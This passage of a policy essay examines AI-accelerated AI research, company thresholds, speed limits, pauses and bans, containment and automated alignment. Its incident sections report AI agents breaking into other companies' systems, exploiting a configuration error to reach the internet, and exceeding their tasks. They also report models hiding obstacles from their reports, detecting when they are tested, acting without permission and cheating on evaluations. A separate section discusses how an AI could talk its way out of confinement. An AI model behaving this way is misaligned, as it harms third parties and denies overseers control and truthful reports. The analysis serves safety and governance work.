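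The writer Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points to the timing, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion and a story about AI that builds better AI would appeal to investors. He also describes METR as close to the industry and says that Anthropic commissioned the study. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. McCandlish said that Anthropic had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to accelerate.

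Anthropic had a commercial motive to exaggerate its progress, but part of METR's evidence suggests that it did not. METR also reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August and concluded that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A company that wanted to exaggerate its progress would have been unlikely to publish such a report three months before the share sale.

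Salvaggio's objection to the benchmarks is stronger. Companies increasingly train models on problems whose answers a computer can mark right or wrong, mostly in coding and mathematics, and the benchmarks test the same skill. More of this training can make a model's scores rise faster without a similar change in its research judgement. He cites the experiment with two unpublished papers, described earlier, in which agents did the engineering but could not tell when an approach had failed.

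METR says the estimate could be too high, partly because of the focus on checkable tasks and partly because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. But METR notes that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that the index had sometimes understated gains in practical use. Coding is also a large part of AI research, so faster progress on checkable tasks can strengthen the feedback loop even if judgement improves more slowly. The 1.9 figure is therefore better evidence about the engineering side of research than about the choice of what to try.

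### What the companies' thresholds would catch

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the two conditions in the policy's July 2026 version. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI's contribution to the research rather than an acceleration in compute or other inputs.

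Anthropic said in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version, thinks it already has. The evidence fits either view, because the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2. METR also compared recent growth with an average, while Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate. If that rate was 20% above the average, the estimate of 1.9 falls to about 1.6. But 1.9 is itself an average over a year, and progress may have been faster by October. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood under the policy, along with new safety and security measures.

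Anthropic may have missed an earlier signal. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's August report described research as significantly faster than it would be without AI, but not yet twice as fast. A blog commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company still rated the risk from automated R&D as "low", but with less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Once models solve nearly every task in a test, it can no longer measure how much better the next model is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

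If so, the public learned of it 16 weeks later. At twice the old rate of progress, 16 weeks is enough for what used to take more than seven months. The August report was not the first to fall short. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and said the argument overlooked how much research could accelerate before AI fully automated it.

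The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model with stronger security. "Critical" means fully automated AI research, indicated by either a superhuman AI research scientist or the development of a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

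The second of those signs would come late, because after three months at five times the 2024 pace, OpenAI would already have made 15 months of progress.

In November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement. According to the system card, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it is the first such model the company has deployed externally, which leaves open whether an internal model reached that level earlier. A survey in OpenAI's November update comes close to the test in the framework. In it, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested, and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Both tendencies make it riskier to judge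 from a model's behaviour whether it has crossed a threshold.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets one threshold for acceleration and another for automation. The company reaches the first when it has used AI to make AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. An earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. A model reaches the second when it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. Google DeepMind then aims for tighter security and prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before it deploys the model widely. Wide deployment includes large-scale use inside the company, which matters because a model can speed up research without being released to customers.

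All three companies judge for themselves whether they have crossed their thresholds. Any limits that follow will come late if a company is slow to notice that it has crossed a threshold or has reasons not to look.

### Getting the warning to people outside

One remedy is to place evaluators inside the companies permanently. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in September 2026 and named METR as a suitable candidate. Altman supported giving independent evaluators employee-like access. The METR study was a separate project, but McCandlish said it illustrated well why embedded evaluators are useful.

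METR needed 11 weeks to reach its estimate, while a permanent team could follow the same data every month. But the team's terms would need to limit the company's power to censor it, or the public would be no better informed than it is now. A government body that could read the unredacted document would help, since it could check the evidence without revealing it to rivals. Mowshowitz wants Congress to go further and subpoena Anthropic for the full document.

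Chan and colleagues propose combining embedded auditors with a legal duty to report their four indicators. OpenAI likewise says that governments should require AI companies to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement. A common duty would need shared definitions, because Anthropic counts the share of work that AI does under light supervision and OpenAI counts successful tasks, so nobody can tell from their figures which company is further along. The duty would also have to cover unreleased models, because reports on released models alone would have left out part of the acceleration that METR found.

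California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, already covers models that a company uses only internally. It requires the largest developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The act does not require them to report how fast their research is accelerating, and three months is a long interval between reports for detecting acceleration in time.

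Growth rates may not be the best trigger, because they take so long to measure. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has begun a series on thresholds for recursive self-improvement. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson, its director for AI security research, asks how to tell recursive self-improvement from routine AI development and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. A rule based on configurations could, for example, require stronger safeguards if an agent can start a large training run or change its own monitoring without a person's approval. An inspector could check this in days from the company's access permissions. However, the rule would miss acceleration that comes mainly from people working with AI assistants, which is the kind METR found at Anthropic.

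## Slowing or banning automated AI research

Once measurements show that AI is speeding up its own development, a company or government can slow the work, stop it at an agreed point or forbid parts of it. Ord gives several reasons to consider this. Self-improvement would probably speed up AI abilities more than it would speed up safety research or society's ability to respond. If models improved in larger jumps, people would have no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. A single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors. A lead of a few months could also grow until one developer dominates the rest.

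Ord lists several possible restrictions: careful monitoring, meaningful human control, speed limits, enforced pauses and bans on certain approaches. Chan and colleagues also want concrete safety requirements that developers must meet before continuing. They want high-stakes experiments to be monitored, with an option to shut them down, and AI research to take place in secure, isolated environments, such as networks with no outside connection.

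| Measure | What it limits | Who would act | Trigger | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on growth | Rise in capability per month or year | A regulator with access to company data | Measured or expected growth above the cap | Test scores of internal models |
| Waiting period | Use of a new model to improve the next one | The company, or an agency that enforces the wait | The end of a frontier model's training | Records of which model ran which job |
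| Pause at a set level | Further training or use | The company or an agency | A model reaches the level without the agreed safeguards | Test results with no matching safety evidence |
| Human approval | Training or use of a successor | Executives, a board or an outside authority | Each new successor | A training run that nobody approved |
| Ban on some self-improvement | Research that AI directs or carries out | A legislature and its inspectors | The forbidden activity itself | Logs, access permissions, reports from staff |
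| Ban on superintelligence | Any system far beyond human ability | Governments | An attempt to build one | Indirect signs, such as forbidden research |

### Speed limits

To enforce a cap on growth, a regulator has to measure growth accurately. Suppose the cap is 15 points a year on a capability index. The regulator warns any developer that exceeds the cap and shuts down the research of any developer that reaches twice the cap, or 30 points. Evaluators report that one developer's true rate is between 1.1 and 2.9 times the cap, or 16.5 to 43.5 points a year. The developer should get a warning if its rate is at the low end and stop its research if it is at the high end, and the regulator can't tell from this estimate which response is right.

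Real measurements are not much more precise. METR's interval for Anthropic is 1.5 to 2.8. The regulator in the example could wait for more data, but in three months a developer gaining 43.5 points a year would gain about 11, nearly three-quarters of the annual allowance.

The regulator therefore has to decide in advance whether to apply the cap to the lowest or the highest plausible rate. If it uses the lowest, developers benefit from keeping their data vague. If it uses the highest, it will sometimes shut down a developer that is barely over the cap, but developers will have a strong reason to supply better data.

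Measurements of growth also come late, because a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research behind it is over, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A trigger based on forecasts can work sooner but is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them, and it kept its forecasts out of METR's public report.

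Developers would also need a common measure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, suggests perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

Perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each actual next piece of text. If p is always 1/8, the perplexity is 8, as if the model were choosing blindly among eight options. A better model has a lower perplexity. The measure changes smoothly and doesn't depend on a set of test questions that models eventually master. However, two companies can compare their figures only if they use the same text and divide it into pieces the same way. Training a model to use tools or finish long tasks can also make it much better at research without lowering its perplexity, so a cap on perplexity alone would miss some of the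 most relevant gains.

A limit on released models alone would miss the acceleration inside companies. Suppose a company's internal models gain 30 points a year while it holds its releases to 15. After two years the internal models are 30 points ahead, but its releases still comply with the limit. The limit would also give the company a reason to hold back its best models and use more of its chips for research. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who estimates that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as the public does, so the same model can achieve more inside the company than outside it.

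A waiting period avoids the need to measure growth precisely. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, includes speed limits among five principles for American legislation. The law would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and a government agency could extend the wait (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). Anthropic itself is trying a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research that helps develop upcoming models (The Business Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

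The effect of a wait before staff can use a new model depends on how much better that model is at research than the old one, which they can keep using. Suppose a generation takes 90 days with the newest model, and work with the previous model goes half as fast. During a 14-day wait, staff do what would take seven days with the new model, so the generation takes 97 days, or 8% longer. A 60-day wait extends it to 120 days, and a 90-day wait to 135. A fixed wait also sets a minimum time for each model's improvements to feed back into research, which in Ord's mathematics rules out a true singularity.

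Checking compliance requires more than counting days, because the rule depends on the purpose of the research. Anthropic will still use a new model for safety and security work during the wait, if it has found the model safe for internal use. But research into how models work, or how to align them, can also make them more capable. An inspector would need to see which jobs the model ran and judge what they were for. The inspector should also check for unfinished versions of the model, since staff could use them for research before the 14 days begin.

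Embedded evaluators could do this, but Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that AI companies have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

### Pauses at set levels

A speed limit restricts how fast AI improves, while a pause at a set level stops improvement there until someone shows that the AI is safe. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, similarly describes pacing as controlling when developers in a given country may build AI above a specified level.

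Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to imply a temporary halt to training if its models' capabilities grew faster than the company could put the necessary safety procedures in place. Anthropic dropped this commitment in the policy's third version, in February 2026. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026), Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

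Nine months later, OpenAI called for a shared version, in which developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI wants the first threshold to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, since more capable models have become harder to monitor. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to a 22 November essay in which Pachocki asked developers to agree on measures of progress and on the improvements in monitoring that each threshold should require. The proposal leaves open who would decide whether a developer's safeguards were sufficient, and OpenAI admits that any standard will need some judgement.

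Amodei would let public authorities block a model's training or deployment if the model reached a certain level without meeting the matching safety and security standards. He also wants developers to assess the risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally.

Mowshowitz supports these requirements but doubts that they would constrain companies, because a company could probably satisfy an auditor without changing its behaviour. He points out that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's law and another for its own decisions.

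Fast progress also makes thresholds easier to overshoot. Suppose thresholds are 10 points apart and one generation gains 25 points. The new model has passed at least two thresholds by the time anyone can test it, and the safeguards for the highest may not exist yet. A speed limit could keep each generation's gain smaller than the distance between thresholds, so that developers would reach them one at a time.

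### Human approval of each successor

Anthropic's current policy has internal veto points for large advances in capability. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the chief executive, the chief science officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that helps choose the board) all have a role. He considers these vetoes among the few parts of the policy that matter, but notes that the company can change the policy at any time. An outside authority with veto power would be harder to overrule.

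Logs should show if someone starts a training run without approval, but they can't show whether the person who approved a run understood the model. Anthropic warned investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up its work, and that these processes could become hard for people to understand or control. According to Zinner, the company's plan for this, which it calls "eyes on everything", is to record all critical AI development and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, so human reviewers would still depend on AI.

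The number of decisions also limits how carefully a person can review each one. A researcher who has to approve 500 experiments in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. Inspectors could ask how long approvals take, how often the reviewer refuses and what happens after a refusal. If a reviewer never refuses anything, the proposals may all be sound, or the reviewer may not be checking them closely.

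### Bans on self-improvement and on superintelligence

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes Hyperdimensional in a personal capacity, distinguishes two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input for making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and develop its successor by itself. Ball says this has never happened, as far as anyone knows. Even people don't design their children's brains to be better than their own.

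The narrowest ban would cover only strong recursion. Ball supports laws that keep people in control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact". But a ban this narrow would leave the AI-assisted acceleration at Anthropic largely unaffected.

ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes a much wider ban in *A Narrow Path* (2024). It would prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems, as part of a plan to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. Deciding which research counts would be difficult. Ord's examples of AI helping to build AI include a more efficient way to multiply matrices, but computers also multiply matrices for graphics and weather forecasting. A ban on every result that made AI training cheaper would cover much of computer science. If the ban covered only work intended to improve AI, inspectors would have to prove intent, and a company could describe the same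 project as general mathematics.

A ban on superintelligence restricts the result of automated AI research rather than the research itself. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed the statement and are also among Chan's co-authors.

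OpenAI proposes a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable. The company says it would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future. Under this plan, developers could keep advancing in steps, whereas the Statement would stop them until both of its conditions were met.

Neither kind of limit is easy to enforce at the boundary. Nobody can test whether a system is superintelligent until it exists, and by then it may be too late to enforce anything. An enforceable ban therefore needs lines that developers would cross earlier, such as the level at which AI can do all of a company's research. Where to draw them depends on how much progress could follow. If the software loop could take AI from that level to superintelligence within months, the ban would have to stop developers well before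 that level.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced work twice in 2026. In July its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for work that could run code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each workload separately before letting it resume.

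*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published in August, describes a further slowdown. The company had halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold longer, until 28 August according to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*. The break-in was one reason for the slowdown. Another, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), was early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's own safety framework.

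OpenAI also introduced a rule for much shorter stops. When its monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, and a regulator with uncertain growth figures would have to consider doing the same.

The next stop came in September, when OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error and briefly gained limited access to the internet. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* (2026) dates the error to 2 September, but the Press Trust of India gave 20 September. NBC News, as cited in The Insider's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей после серии инцидентов* (2026), linked the pause to a different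 disclosure, made hours earlier, that OpenAI was examining incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their tasks on US government websites. The company warned that there could be more pauses.

OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to restart, and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, with no internet access during frontier training. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed those in its working defences, but 24.kg's *После усиления защиты OpenAI возобновила обучение ИИ-моделей* (2026) reported that the researchers had not yet confirmed every fix.

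Anthropic's delay was different because, according to Amodei, no actual or suspected incident caused it. The company moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve alignment and protect its models from theft. Small-scale research continued. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues. Anthropic also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, but the Bulgarian site Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November.

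At the start of December, OpenAI is therefore training its most capable models again. Anthropic's next pretraining run is on hold until January, and will stay on hold longer if the company isn't satisfied with its security and safety work by then.

None of these stops began because progress had passed a set speed. It is easier to stop after an incident, because staff then know which faults to fix before they restart, while fast progress alone doesn't show them what to fix. Anthropic's delay comes closest to a stop for speed, since the company announced it less than three weeks after declaring that it had met its acceleration threshold. But meeting the threshold did not itself require a stop, and Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications. Its conditions for restarting are better security and alignment, and it has not said that progress must slow down first.

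### Objections to slowing down

Some critics doubt that there is anything unusual to slow. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) warned that full self-improvement might make it harder for people to keep control. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* (2026) quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who saw no cause for concern and thought progress might or might not speed up. Anthropic's main evidence at the time was that AI was writing more of the company's code. METR's study has since strengthened the case that progress is speeding up, but not the case that it is dangerous.

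Ball accepts that progress may become very fast, and that even weak recursion could make leading systems considerably more dangerous. He wants embedded evaluators, audits and public disclosure of incidents, but he objects to restricting the use of AI in AI research as such. He argues that the same abilities that raise the risks could produce new medicines and materials, and that any software weakness a model finds was already there for attackers to use. He also points out that every leading company relies on AI to monitor other AI and to do safety research.

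Ball also questions how much recursion METR observed. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but Anthropic also uses compute when it runs its models for coding, experiment design and data generation, and companies have greatly increased this use. If that drives the acceleration, Anthropic's budget limits the acceleration.

A waiting period answers part of Ball's objection because it delays one use of a model but lets safety work continue. Someone who thinks that even weak recursion could quickly lead to a loss of control would still want limits on AI-assisted research before strong recursion begins, and would have to accept losing some useful research.

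Slowing down could allow time to improve alignment and tighten security around biology labs, even if the same systems arrive only a few months later. The economics writer Noah Smith, who says he has not joined the debate, gives this common argument in his introduction to the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement*. Whether the delay changes the outcome depends on how people use it. Anthropic's staff used their six weeks to repair security faults, but a company that simply waited would face the same risks in January.

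Amodei rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from AI, and thinks it can be built safely. Mowshowitz asks whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If Amodei said yes, the disagreement would mostly be about whether an agreement between rivals could work, but if he said no, it would depend on how safe he thinks the technology is.

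The hardest practical objection is that algorithms can be developed without a visible facility. A better training method can fit in a short file, and an experiment to test it may look like any other job in a data centre. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the barriers to controlling the technology as extraordinary. A new method usually matters most when it is used to train a large model, which few companies can do, so inspectors could concentrate on those companies and examine all of their AI research. But some improvements, including better scaffolding and fine-tuning, work on existing models. A small group could develop these in secret and immediately use them on any model it already had.

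## Keeping self-improving systems aligned and contained

If people can't stop an intelligence explosion, or choose not to, they can still try to make the resulting AI safe. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers divided the methods for this into internal constraints, which shape how a system works and above all its goals, and external constraints, which limit what it can reach. Alignment relies mostly on internal constraints, and containment on external ones.

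### Constraints on what AI wants and what it can reach

Developers can write an AI's goals directly, or they can reward certain behaviour in training, which gives them less control over the result. Chalmers warned that the goals don't have to be hostile to cause a disaster. If a very powerful AI valued scientific progress and was indifferent to human survival, people could not expect to survive in the long run. Getting the first system right would not be enough, because even an AI that wanted its successors to share its values might have to build one during a crisis, without time to get those values right.

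One of Chalmers's suggestions was to give the first systems a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people could study each generation before deciding whether to build the next. This resembles a waiting period, except that it relies on the AI's own goals for enforcement. He considered this approach far from foolproof.

Chalmers leaned towards Hume's view that a mind can be highly intelligent and still want almost anything. If Hume was right, greater intelligence would not correct bad initial values. A follower of Kant might hope instead that a more rational mind would also be more moral, and that later generations would therefore improve on the values they inherited.

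Chalmers considered an external constraint, running AI inside a simulated world. He called the ideal version, which nothing can escape, a leakproof singularity, and concluded that it was impossible or at least pointless. People have to observe an AI to learn anything from it, and what they observe can influence them. An AI could tell them which diseases it would cure if they released it. Even without a conversation, an AI that had read human texts could work out what would persuade an observer. The designers would also have to keep information from getting in, and even then the simulated world might contain clues about the designers. Chalmers thought that a superintelligence that wanted to leave would almost certainly succeed, but that a virtual world could still make early, weaker systems safer to study.

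The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replied in *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012) with a protocol for more secure confinement. He claimed only that confinement might delay harm from the AI while people benefited from its work.

Suppose an AI's operators ask it only questions with eight possible answers, so each answer carries 3 bits. A 2,000-character page of code is about 16,000 bits, so the AI would need more than 5,000 answers to transmit it. This makes the channel nearly useless for designing a successor, but a single wrong answer about whether the successor is safe could still do great damage.

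### What the impossibility proof shows

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues tried to settle the matter mathematically. Their proof builds on Alan Turing's discovery that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever.

Suppose someone had a program called Harm that could examine any other program, together with its input, and always determine correctly whether running it would harm people. For any program T, we could write a new program that runs T and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program harms people if and only if T stops, so anyone could use Harm to find out whether T stops. Turing showed that no program can do that in every case, so Harm cannot exist.

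The paper then assumes that a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. It defines containment as blocking the AI whenever it would do harm and letting it act otherwise. No procedure can always do both, because it would need Harm to determine whether the AI would do harm.

The proof rules out a perfect test that works for every program. It doesn't show that every AI is impossible to check, or how often an imperfect test would fail. A program that adds two numbers and stops, for example, is easy to prove safe. An inspector could also block every program that can't be proved safe. This would stop all the harmful programs but also many harmless ones, so it doesn't meet the paper's definition of containment, though a regulator might accept it. Real computers also have limited memory, so it is possible in principle to determine whether a program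 running on one is harmful, but for any serious AI the calculation would take impossibly long.

The proof also doesn't show that isolation fails. It assumes that isolating T from the outside world makes it harmless, and all the harm comes from one clearly labelled operation at the end. An operator could disable that operation and leave the rest running. Real AI systems have no such label on their harmful actions, and Chalmers worried that a harmful message could look like a helpful one.

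Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use their phones even though nobody can prove ordinary software completely safe either. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. Engineers do prove some programs correct, for example in train scheduling, but only by restricting the programs and their inputs. Such restrictions would make a superintelligence much less useful. The proof is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises zero risk, including a developer who says that another AI has guaranteed it. But most safeguards are only meant to reduce the risk, and the proof doesn't rule that out.

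### Why self-improvement makes alignment harder

Companies already use models to generate training data for other models and to grade their answers. A flaw in one model can therefore pass to its successor even if no AI intends it. A misaligned model could also corrupt its successors deliberately, as Ord feared.

Small risks of misalignment add up over many generations of systems. If each hand-over from one system to the next preserves alignment with probability 0.99, and the hand-overs are independent, the chance that alignment survives 50 of them is 0.99^50, or about 0.61. If the probability per hand-over is 0.999, that chance is about 0.95. Developers would struggle to tell these two cases apart, because they won't have hundreds of hand-overs to measure the failure rate from.

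Independence is also a doubtful assumption. Developers are likely to reuse the same methods from one generation to the next, so a flaw in a method could affect every hand-over. The risk may also grow as the systems become harder to understand. The table compares four invented cases:

| Risk at each hand-over | Chance that alignment survives 10 hand-overs | Chance that it survives 50 |
|---|---|---|
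| 1%, independent | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0.1%, independent | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 10% if the shared method is flawed, which has a 10% chance; otherwise none | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 0.1% at first, growing by a tenth each time | 0.98 | 0.30 |

With a shared method, the average risk at the first hand-over is again 1%, but the chance of surviving all 50 hand-overs is much higher than 0.61, because the outcome depends on whether that one method is sound. Early success is weak evidence that it is, since even a flawed method would get through the first ten hand-overs about a third of the time. If the risk grows over successive generations, early success is even more misleading, because most of the danger comes after the first ten.

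Review between generations can cut a 1% risk of failure to 0.1% if reviewers catch nine out of ten failures and developers repair them. But an AI reviewer with the same training as the system it reviews may miss the most important flaws.

A newer model can be less aligned than its predecessor. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's internal alignment tests. GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission. OpenAI therefore cancelled the release in September 2026, which is how a check between generations should work. OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base model, so the training of those models has to correct the problem.

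### Having AI do the alignment research

AI that speeds up research into its own capabilities might also speed up research into its safety. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* on ten known problems, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with harmful requests.

For each problem, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models. Each attempt used one chip and about 30 minutes of training. The agents shared their results but could not see the test questions or use a stronger model to produce the training data. A separate program scored each trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and rejected it if its general abilities had clearly declined.

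For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new score − original score) / (best possible score − original score)

If a model improves from 60 to 80 on a scale with a maximum of 100, it has gained 20 of the 40 available points, so the share is 0.5. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. For example, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3. An agent that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero overall.

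On all ten problems, the top-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never worked on. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, in nearly all cases, to conversations in which an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. The agents needed several benchmarks to achieve this, because those that worked on only one found methods that didn't generalise.

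The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the comparison favours the AI. The researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after a test, while the AI's result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which will have done well by luck. The difference in cost still matters for anyone planning a safety programme, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

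The experiment closest to self-improvement used Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that brought the early version's alignment score to 65%. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is encouraging evidence that a weaker model can help align a stronger one. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the final score.

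Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of the methods they reported came from those 39. They caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The main limitation is that the agents need something to measure. If a failure is new or rare, there may be no benchmark for it. Some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, which makes experiments on them slow. One chip can run 150 half-hour experiments in about three days, but it would need 450 days if each experiment took three days. Alignment could then fall behind capability research, where feedback is easier to get.

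Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI systems doing alignment research could make serious mistakes even without intending to deceive anyone. Deciding whether a system is safe involves judgements that people make badly and cannot easily check, such as how much a laboratory test reveals about behaviour in the real world. If developers train AI to produce research that reviewers approve, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers are worst at noticing.

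Combining the evidence is also hard. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing each of five tests. Its chance of passing all five is 1 in 100,000 if the tests are independent, but could be as high as 10% if they share a blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues expect research by AI to have more shared errors than research by people, because the agents have the same weights, data and training.

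An overconfident assessment of a powerful AI could lead people to release it before anyone found the error. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible ether, but the mistake did no great harm.

The two papers are compatible because the ten problems in the experiment were chosen for being measurable. AI may soon be very good at fixing the alignment failures that people already know how to test for. Good scores would then give little information about the failures nobody can test for, but developers might still treat the scores as permission to continue.

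### AI that answers questions but has no goals

Another approach is to build AI that has no goals and takes no actions. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system, called "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would form theories about the world from data and use them to answer questions, with an estimate of its uncertainty. People could use it for science. They could also use it as a guardrail on an AI agent, by asking how likely the agent's next action was to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk was too high.

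Chalmers thought AI of this kind might be a useful first step, but he expected the approach to be unstable in the long run because someone would eventually build autonomous systems. Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that people will give goals to AIs that have none and turn non-agents into agents, because competition rewards whoever lets AI do more on its own.

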